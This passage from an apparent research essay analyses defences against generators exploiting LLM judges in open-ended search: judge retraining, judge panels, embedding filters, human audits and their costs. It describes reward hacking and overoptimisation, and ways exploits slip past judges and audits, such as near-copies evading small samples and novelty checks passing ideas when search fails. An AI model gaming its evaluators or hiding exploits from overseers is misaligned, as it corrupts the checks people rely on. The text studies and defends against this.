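*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that scores answers to maths problems. After each training step, the judge learns from pairs of right and wrong answers. A rule-based program picks the right ones by comparing the final answer with the known solution. It overlooks many correct answers, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. A language model then turns a right answer into a wrong one to complete the pair.

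With a frozen judge, a small Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, while the judge's scores rose almost to the maximum. Accuracy rose to 58.0% with the updated judge. But the two judges were about equally accurate on a standard test of answer-checking, at 89% to 90%. The updates must have helped on answers that the test doesn't contain, so a team can't use a general benchmark to tell whether retraining has worked.

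The method would be hard to copy for interestingness, because without the rule there would be no reliable source of right answers. Using the rule alone as the reward gave 57.5%, so the judge added only half a point. The wrong answers in the pairs weren't exploits that the generator had found, which makes it harder to say why the updates helped.

When no such rule exists, people can supply the labels at longer intervals. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated this with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they used the large model to compare the generator's latest outputs, trained a much smaller judge on the comparisons, and then trained the generator against that judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the large model's shrank from round to round, but most versions of the method improved little after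 the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

They found that training each new judge on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the generator from its original state each time was safest, because a generator that had started to exploit the judge often failed to recover, even with a better judge. In a search, an archive full of exploits might also make it hard for the generator to recover, because the generator reads its examples from the archive. That would be a reason to return to an archive from before the exploit as well as replace the judge.

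Other researchers try to do without new labels. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge frozen and trains a model to write the criteria the judge applies. This model is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to prefer the better of two answers. Some pairs consist of a recent answer from the generator and an older one, with the recent one assumed to be better. The resulting generator averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 59.7% for one trained against a strong conventional reward model. But the assumption fails when an exploit is spreading, because the recent answers are then the ones that contain it, and the model would learn to write criteria that reward it.

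*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) identifies a related trap. Its system also writes new criteria for each set of answers, and part of the reward depends on whether a criterion separates them. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, that part is proportional to

$$v(1-v),$$

which is largest when the answers split evenly. The formula gives the same value if every verdict flips from yes to no, so it can reward a criterion that favours the worse answers, or one that separates them by something trivial such as length. The researchers therefore also test the criteria on lists of answers whose order of quality is already known. An interestingness judge would need a similar set of ranked examples, and people would have to keep it up to date as the search moved into new territory.

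When an experiment can measure a candidate's value, the labels for retraining the judge come from outside the search loop. The system in *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) updates its scoring model after every new measurement, such as the binding energy of an antibody design, but no comparable measurement can determine whether a story is interesting.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes large-scale repairs. Before training, the developers had agents search for weaknesses in the training tasks and fixed the ones they found, over several rounds. During training, they kept auditing the models' attempts and gave no reward for confirmed exploits. These stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but the true rate may be higher because the audits could have missed some.

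### What a new judge costs

Labels are likely to be the largest expense. If 1% of an archive's items are exploits, a team has to review about 10,000 random items to find 100 of them. At the rates in the earlier studies, rating each item once would cost $2,500 for short videos and $250,000 for research ideas. Sampling the highest-scoring items can greatly reduce this cost, but then the retrained judge learns mostly about exploits that score very high. Nguyen and colleagues were able to get 9,000 negative examples for their photograph classifier only because they labelled evolved images in bulk, and the Picbreeder result was a drawback of doing so.

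The compute needed for training ranges from none, for a new instruction, to days. The photograph classifier took about ten days to train on a single graphics processor of the time. Measuring exposure takes fairly little compute by comparison. Lyu and colleagues spent about 12 of their study's 242 GPU hours on audits.

Testing can easily use more tokens than the repair. In a run for which Wahi kept full accounts, diagnosing the failures, drafting a revision and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), while running the test cases took about 45 million. Those tests ran a whole contract-review system, and a judge needs only one call per item, so the gap would be smaller. But the test set grows with every repair. If each round adds 100 cases and reruns all the earlier ones, ten rounds take 5,500 calls. The training data grow in the same way if the team keeps everything,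 as advised.

The last drawback of retraining the judge is that scores from before and after aren't comparable. Suppose the new judge rescores the archive and the average falls from 8.1 to 7.4. The archive hasn't changed, so the whole drop comes from the judge, but a chart of the average over time would make the archive look as if it had got worse. Subtracting 0.7 from the old scores doesn't fix this, because the retraining was meant to lower some items' scores much more than others.

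The cleanest solution is to have the new judge score every item the archive has ever held. If the archive only grows, like OMNI-EPIC's, this takes a single pass with one call per item. An archive that replaces its entries has to keep the old ones so that they can be rescored. A sample of rejected candidates is also worth keeping, since some may be good items that the new judge would accept.

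## Combining the defences and counting their costs

The five defences leave different gaps, which is a good reason to combine them. Running all five on every candidate would waste money, because cheap checks can often reject a candidate before the expensive checks run.

### One candidate's route to the archive

Take the old box-pushing task described as a rescue mission. It should never enter the archive, but it could get quite far.

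1. The system runs the task's code and tests its success function on a robot that stands still. If the function returned "true" for that robot, the system would reject the task. Here the code is sound, so the task passes.

2. An embedding check finds a similarity of 0.80 to the plain box task, below the rejection limit of 0.95. The check is still useful, because it retrieves the ten nearest neighbours for the judge, including the plain task.

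3. A judge from a different model family than the generator compares the task with those neighbours. It misses the duplication and gives the task 9 out of 10.

4. Most of the first judge's verdicts are final, but doubtful cases and very high scores go to two more judges. They give the task 8 and 4. The mean of 7 is enough for acceptance, and the disagreement puts the task on a list for human review.

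5. The archive stores the task with its parents, its scores and the version of each judge.

6. At the next audit, two people watch videos of the robot doing this task and its neighbours, and recognise the old task.

7. The team retrains the judge on the exploit, with examples that separate the fault from the rescue theme. The new judge then rescores the archive, including everything descended from the task.

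The order of the automatic checks follows from their prices. Suppose filter A rejects a share $r_A$ of candidates at a price of $p_A$ each, filter B rejects $r_B$ at $p_B$, and their rejections are independent. Running A first costs $p_A+(1-r_A)p_B$ per candidate, and running B first costs $p_B+(1-r_B)p_A$. A should therefore go first when

$$\frac{r_A}{p_A}>\frac{r_B}{p_B},$$

that is, when it rejects more candidates per dollar. At the prices below, the first two checks reject thousands of candidates per dollar and the judge about 41.

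If a candidate has to pass every filter, the order of the filters changes only how much work the filtering takes. For the panel in step 4, order also affects the results, because the panel can't restore a candidate that the first judge has rejected.

### A budget for 10,000 candidates

Let $N$ be the number of candidates, $f_s$ the share that reaches stage $s$, and $p_s$ the price of that stage per candidate. With $n$ human ratings at $L$ each and a retraining cost of $R$, the defences cost

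$$C=N\sum_s f_s\,p_s+nL+R.$$

This leaves out the cost of generating the candidates and of any training or simulation after acceptance.

Suppose an open-weight model writes the candidates, and each candidate is about 500 tokens long. The judge reads a candidate with its ten neighbours and some instructions, which takes about 6,000 input tokens, and writes a verdict of 500 output tokens. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon costs $3 and $15, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. One verdict costs 1.7 cents with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.55 cents with Gemini 4 Neon. Embeddings cost $0.02 per million tokens, according to the unofficial price table *OpenAI API Pricing*.

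All the pass rates in this budget are assumptions.

| Stage | Candidates | Assumed result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks, two seconds each | 10,000 | 25% fail | $0.28 |
| Embedding check | 7,500 | 20% rejected | $0.08 |
| First judge (GPT-6 Sol) | 6,000 | 70% rejected, 15% accepted, 15% sent on | $102.00 |
| Two more judges (Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 900 | Half accepted | $38.25 |
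| Total | | 1,350 items in the archive | $140.61 |

Sending all 10,000 candidates to all three judges would cost $595, more than four times as much. Slightly over half of the saving comes from the first two checks, and the rest comes from using the second and third judges on only 900 candidates.

The assumed failure rate in the first row may be too low. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for faster programs for graphics processors. Without a first stage to produce a correct starting program, the search spent over a quarter of its budget on candidates that failed to compile or got stuck. In another search, discussed below, only about half of the generated programs were valid.

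The share of doubtful cases could also be higher. Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges were much more uncertain about sets that included generated ideas than about human ideas alone, so a trial on human work would underestimate the panel's workload. If the first judge passed on 60% of its candidates instead of 15%, the total would rise to about $255. Reasoning can add to the bill because Google charges for it as output. A Gemini verdict with 5,000 output tokens would cost 9.3 cents instead of 2.55.

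How much a cheaper first judge saves depends on the share of candidates it sends to the full panel. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol, and if it sent on only 15% of its candidates, the total would fall to about $59. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a first judge with near-chance accuracy sends on 90% to 100% of the items. At 95%, the total would be about $345.

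Human ratings can cost so much that these differences hardly matter. Four audits of 50 items each, with two ratings per item, need 400 ratings. At the rates from earlier studies, these would cost $100 for short robot videos and $10,000 for research ideas. The $454 saved by not using the full panel everywhere would pay for only 18 expert reviews of research ideas.

Retraining is cheap if the team only changes the judge's prompt. If it does this twice, halfway through and at the end, with 300 test items each time, testing the judge and rescoring the archive take 2,625 verdicts. These cost about $22 at OpenAI's half-price rate for work that can wait. Fine-tuning an OpenAI model may not be an option, because the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. A team starting now could fine-tune an open-weight judge instead.

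The right balance depends on how much work follows acceptance. If the 1,350 accepted items were OMNI-EPIC tasks, training agents on them would take at least 1,350 hours, which would easily justify extra judge calls. For short texts, each rejection by the embedding check saves only about 2.3 cents, so the designer might use the embeddings only to retrieve neighbours and block near-identical copies.

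### What the later judges add

The savings are well supported, but calling in stronger judges improves accuracy only slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two very cheap judges with three language-model judges on 5,003 judgments of essays, chat replies and other texts that people had also rated. The cheap judges return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each cheap judge was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

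The researchers then simulated systems in which the cheap judge decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. Even with confidence thresholds chosen using the human labels, these systems beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. When one of the cheap judges was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other cheap judge, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

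An effective exploit produces a confident wrong verdict, so a system that sends only doubtful cases to the panel would never send the exploit. Sending the highest scores as well would get the exploit to the panel, but the other judges may well make the same mistake as the first. Nobody in this study was selecting texts to fool the judges, and a search could make their errors overlap more. This is another reason for the human audit to include the highest scores, even after a panel has approved them.

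### Good candidates lost along the way

A good candidate can fail at five points in this pipeline: the deterministic checks, the embedding check, the first judge, the panel, and the rescoring by a retrained judge. Suppose every candidate faces all five, and each filter wrongly rejects 3% of good conventional candidates and 10% of good unusual ones. If the mistakes are independent, the shares that survive are

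$$0.97^5\approx86\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.90^5\approx59\%.$$

A 10% loss at one filter might not worry anyone, but together the filters remove 41% of the good unusual work.

This loss can then recur in each round of the loop. If unusual items make up 20% of the good candidates, they make up about 15% of the good items in the archive. If the generator reproduces that mix in its next candidates, the share falls to about 11% after a second round and 7.5% after a third.

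The middle row below shows how correlated errors change the result. All five filters reject the same 6% of good unusual ideas, and their remaining mistakes are independent. Each filter still rejects 10% in total, and the correlation between any two filters is 0.57, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier judges. The last two columns assume that the generator proposes new versions of each idea and that only the independent mistakes vary between versions.

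| Filters' mistakes | Lost on the first attempt | Still lost after three attempts | Lost however often the generator tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 7% | 0% |
| Partly shared | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared mistakes among the judges reduce the first loss but make part of it permanent. Any idea proposed often enough will eventually get past judges whose mistakes are independent, but when the mistakes are shared, some kinds of idea never enter the archive, much as a whole category of correct answers disappeared in Yue and Vance's experiments.

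Correlation between filters also weakens their protection against exploits, as it does in a panel of judges. Independent filters stop more exploits but reject more good work on any one attempt, and adding more of them increases those rejections.

Designers can measure the combined loss directly by planting 100 good, unusual items among the candidates and counting how many reach the archive. If 59 do, the true survival rate is probably within about ten points of 59%. Testing each filter separately would give this figure only if the designers also knew how the filters' mistakes overlap.

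Another option is to reject fewer ideas. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* describes Robin, an automated-discovery system in which a language model compares hypotheses in pairs on five criteria, including novelty. The system discards nothing, and people use the ranking to choose which experiments to run. This avoids rejecting unusual ideas outright, though a low rank in a long list can have much the same effect.

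### When one defence weakens another

A panel and a held-out judge from the same model families can fail on the same inputs. The panel in the budget already uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a held-out judge from any of these companies would probably repeat some of the panel's mistakes.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) suggests how misleading this could be. In 50 cases, experts and language models each chose the less obvious of two research questions, one a reference question and the other generated. The models agreed with each other 62% of the time and the experts 54%, but experts and models agreed only 30% to 40% of the time. Both experts preferred the reference questions overall, while the models favoured the generated ones. If one of these models had been the held-out judge, it would often have confirmed the other's mistakes.

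A better arrangement would be to remove Claude from the panel and keep it as the held-out judge. At the correlation Kohli measured, this lowers the panel's effective number of judges from 1.68 to 1.44, but a somewhat more independent check seems worth that loss.

Retraining the judge makes the old archive scores stale, and it can also change which candidates reach the panel. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and every candidate above 9, or 2.3% of them, goes to the panel for extra scrutiny. If a new judge scores everything 0.7 lower, only 0.35% exceed 9, so the panel sees less than a sixth as many high scorers. Sending the panel a fixed percentage of candidates, taken from the top of the ranking, avoids this problem.

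An embedding check can hide an exploit's spread from a small audit. If the generator makes 40 near-copies of an exploit for an archive of about 1,000 items and there is no check, all 40 get in, and a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the check rejects 35 of them, the chance falls to about 22%. But the generator is still copying the exploit, and the five copies that got in can still become parents. Auditors could detect this from the rejection log without extra computation, because the 35 rejected candidates would all have the same few nearest neighbours.

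Audit results are also no longer an independent check once the team uses them to adjust the judge, a threshold or a prompt. If the team tunes on half of the 400 ratings and reserves the other half, the margin of error on the reserved half is about 1.4 times as wide as with all 400. Restoring the original precision takes 200 more ratings, which would cost $50 for robot videos or $5,000 for research ideas.

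A novelty check can also approve an idea because its search failed. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* describes another system, CoI-Agent, whose novelty check retrieves papers and compares an idea with them. If the search finds nothing, the idea counts as novel, so unfamiliar wording could help an old idea pass. If the check finds a similar paper, the generator receives that paper and an explanation, which show it what to change. It can then try again, with no limit on attempts. A combined pipeline would be safer if it treated an empty search as doubtful and limited retries.

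### The five defences side by side

The costs in this table come from the worked budget.

| Defence | Exploits it catches | Exploits it misses | Money | Lost variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of judges | Those that work on only one judge, and lucky high scores | Those that work on most of the panel | $38 for two more opinions on 900 candidates | High with strict voting rules, or when the judges share a bias against unusual work |
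| Separate generator and judge | Self-preference, and writing to criteria the generator has read | Errors that different models share, and exploits found by trial and error | No extra calls | Low, unless the separate judge is less accurate |
| Embedding check | Near-copies of archived exploits | The first exploit of a kind, and reworded copies | $0.08 | Small but real variations, and corrected versions of faulty items |
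| Human audit | Errors that language models share, and exploits nobody expected | Rare exploits, and weak ideas that read well | $100 to $10,000 | Low if people judge groups of items, higher if single ratings decide |
| Retraining the judge | Known exploits and others like them | The next kind of exploit | $22 for testing and rescoring, plus labels | High if the judge learns to reject a style |

### Systems that already combine several defences

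Several published systems combine some of these defences. AC/DC, the system described in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, is the closest to the full pipeline. It has a novelty judge, code checks, and filters for impossible tasks and incoherent models. The researchers removed parts of the system and measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one model answered correctly in a selected group of three or eight.

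| Part removed | Loss with three models, in points | Loss with eight models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for incoherent models | 2.46 | 1.18 |
| Selection for diverse skills | 2.39 | 0.88 |
| Novelty filter or mutation, one at a time | 0.50 to 1.16 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| All evolutionary components | 2.36 | 7.02 |

The effects aren't additive. With three models, removing everything did slightly less harm than removing one filter. With eight, it did far more harm than expected from the individual losses. The last row also includes mutation and selection, which aren't defences against exploits, so it doesn't measure the defences' combined effect.

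Three experts also checked 47 of AC/DC's generated tasks. They rated 97.8% as correct, 68.9% as unlike standard benchmarks (compared with 10.2% of existing benchmark tasks) and 37.8% as creative (compared with 6.1%). These are good results for the whole system, but the experts didn't rate any tasks from a version without the filters.

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, had a language model design image classifiers over 22 rounds and fine-tuned it on the accepted designs. To be accepted, a design had to run, reach 40% accuracy after brief training, and differ enough from earlier code. Removing the novelty filter cut the number of distinct designs from 455 to 220, and removing the accuracy threshold cut the share of designs above 40% accuracy from 51.1% to 34.0%. Each filter protected a different quality, which is a good argument for using both. But no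 language model judged whether the designs were interesting, and measured accuracy is much harder to inflate with persuasive wording than a judge's score.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) evolved programs that play against each other, for example as pursuer and evader. Its system admits programs much as QD-Rec admits recommendations, except that a program that isn't novel has to outperform its nearest neighbour in the game. This rule did better overall than both a version that kept every novel program regardless of performance and one that only improved a single program per side. The comparison supports combining novelty with quality, but quality was measured by game results, which a judge of stories or ideas doesn't have.

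Smaller combinations have had mixed results. The novelty checker in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) finds related papers with embeddings and reorders them with a language model before giving a verdict. It was 89.66% accurate on 58 ideas and did better than versions with parts removed. Sakarvadia and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding a judge to an embedding filter during a search.

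None of these experiments isolates the joint effect of the five defences on exploitation. Testing every combination would take $2^5=32$ versions of a search, and running each version three times would make 96 runs. At about $141 a run, the automatic checks would cost around $13,500. Rating 50 items from each run, with two ratings per item, would add $2,400 for short robot videos or $240,000 for research ideas.
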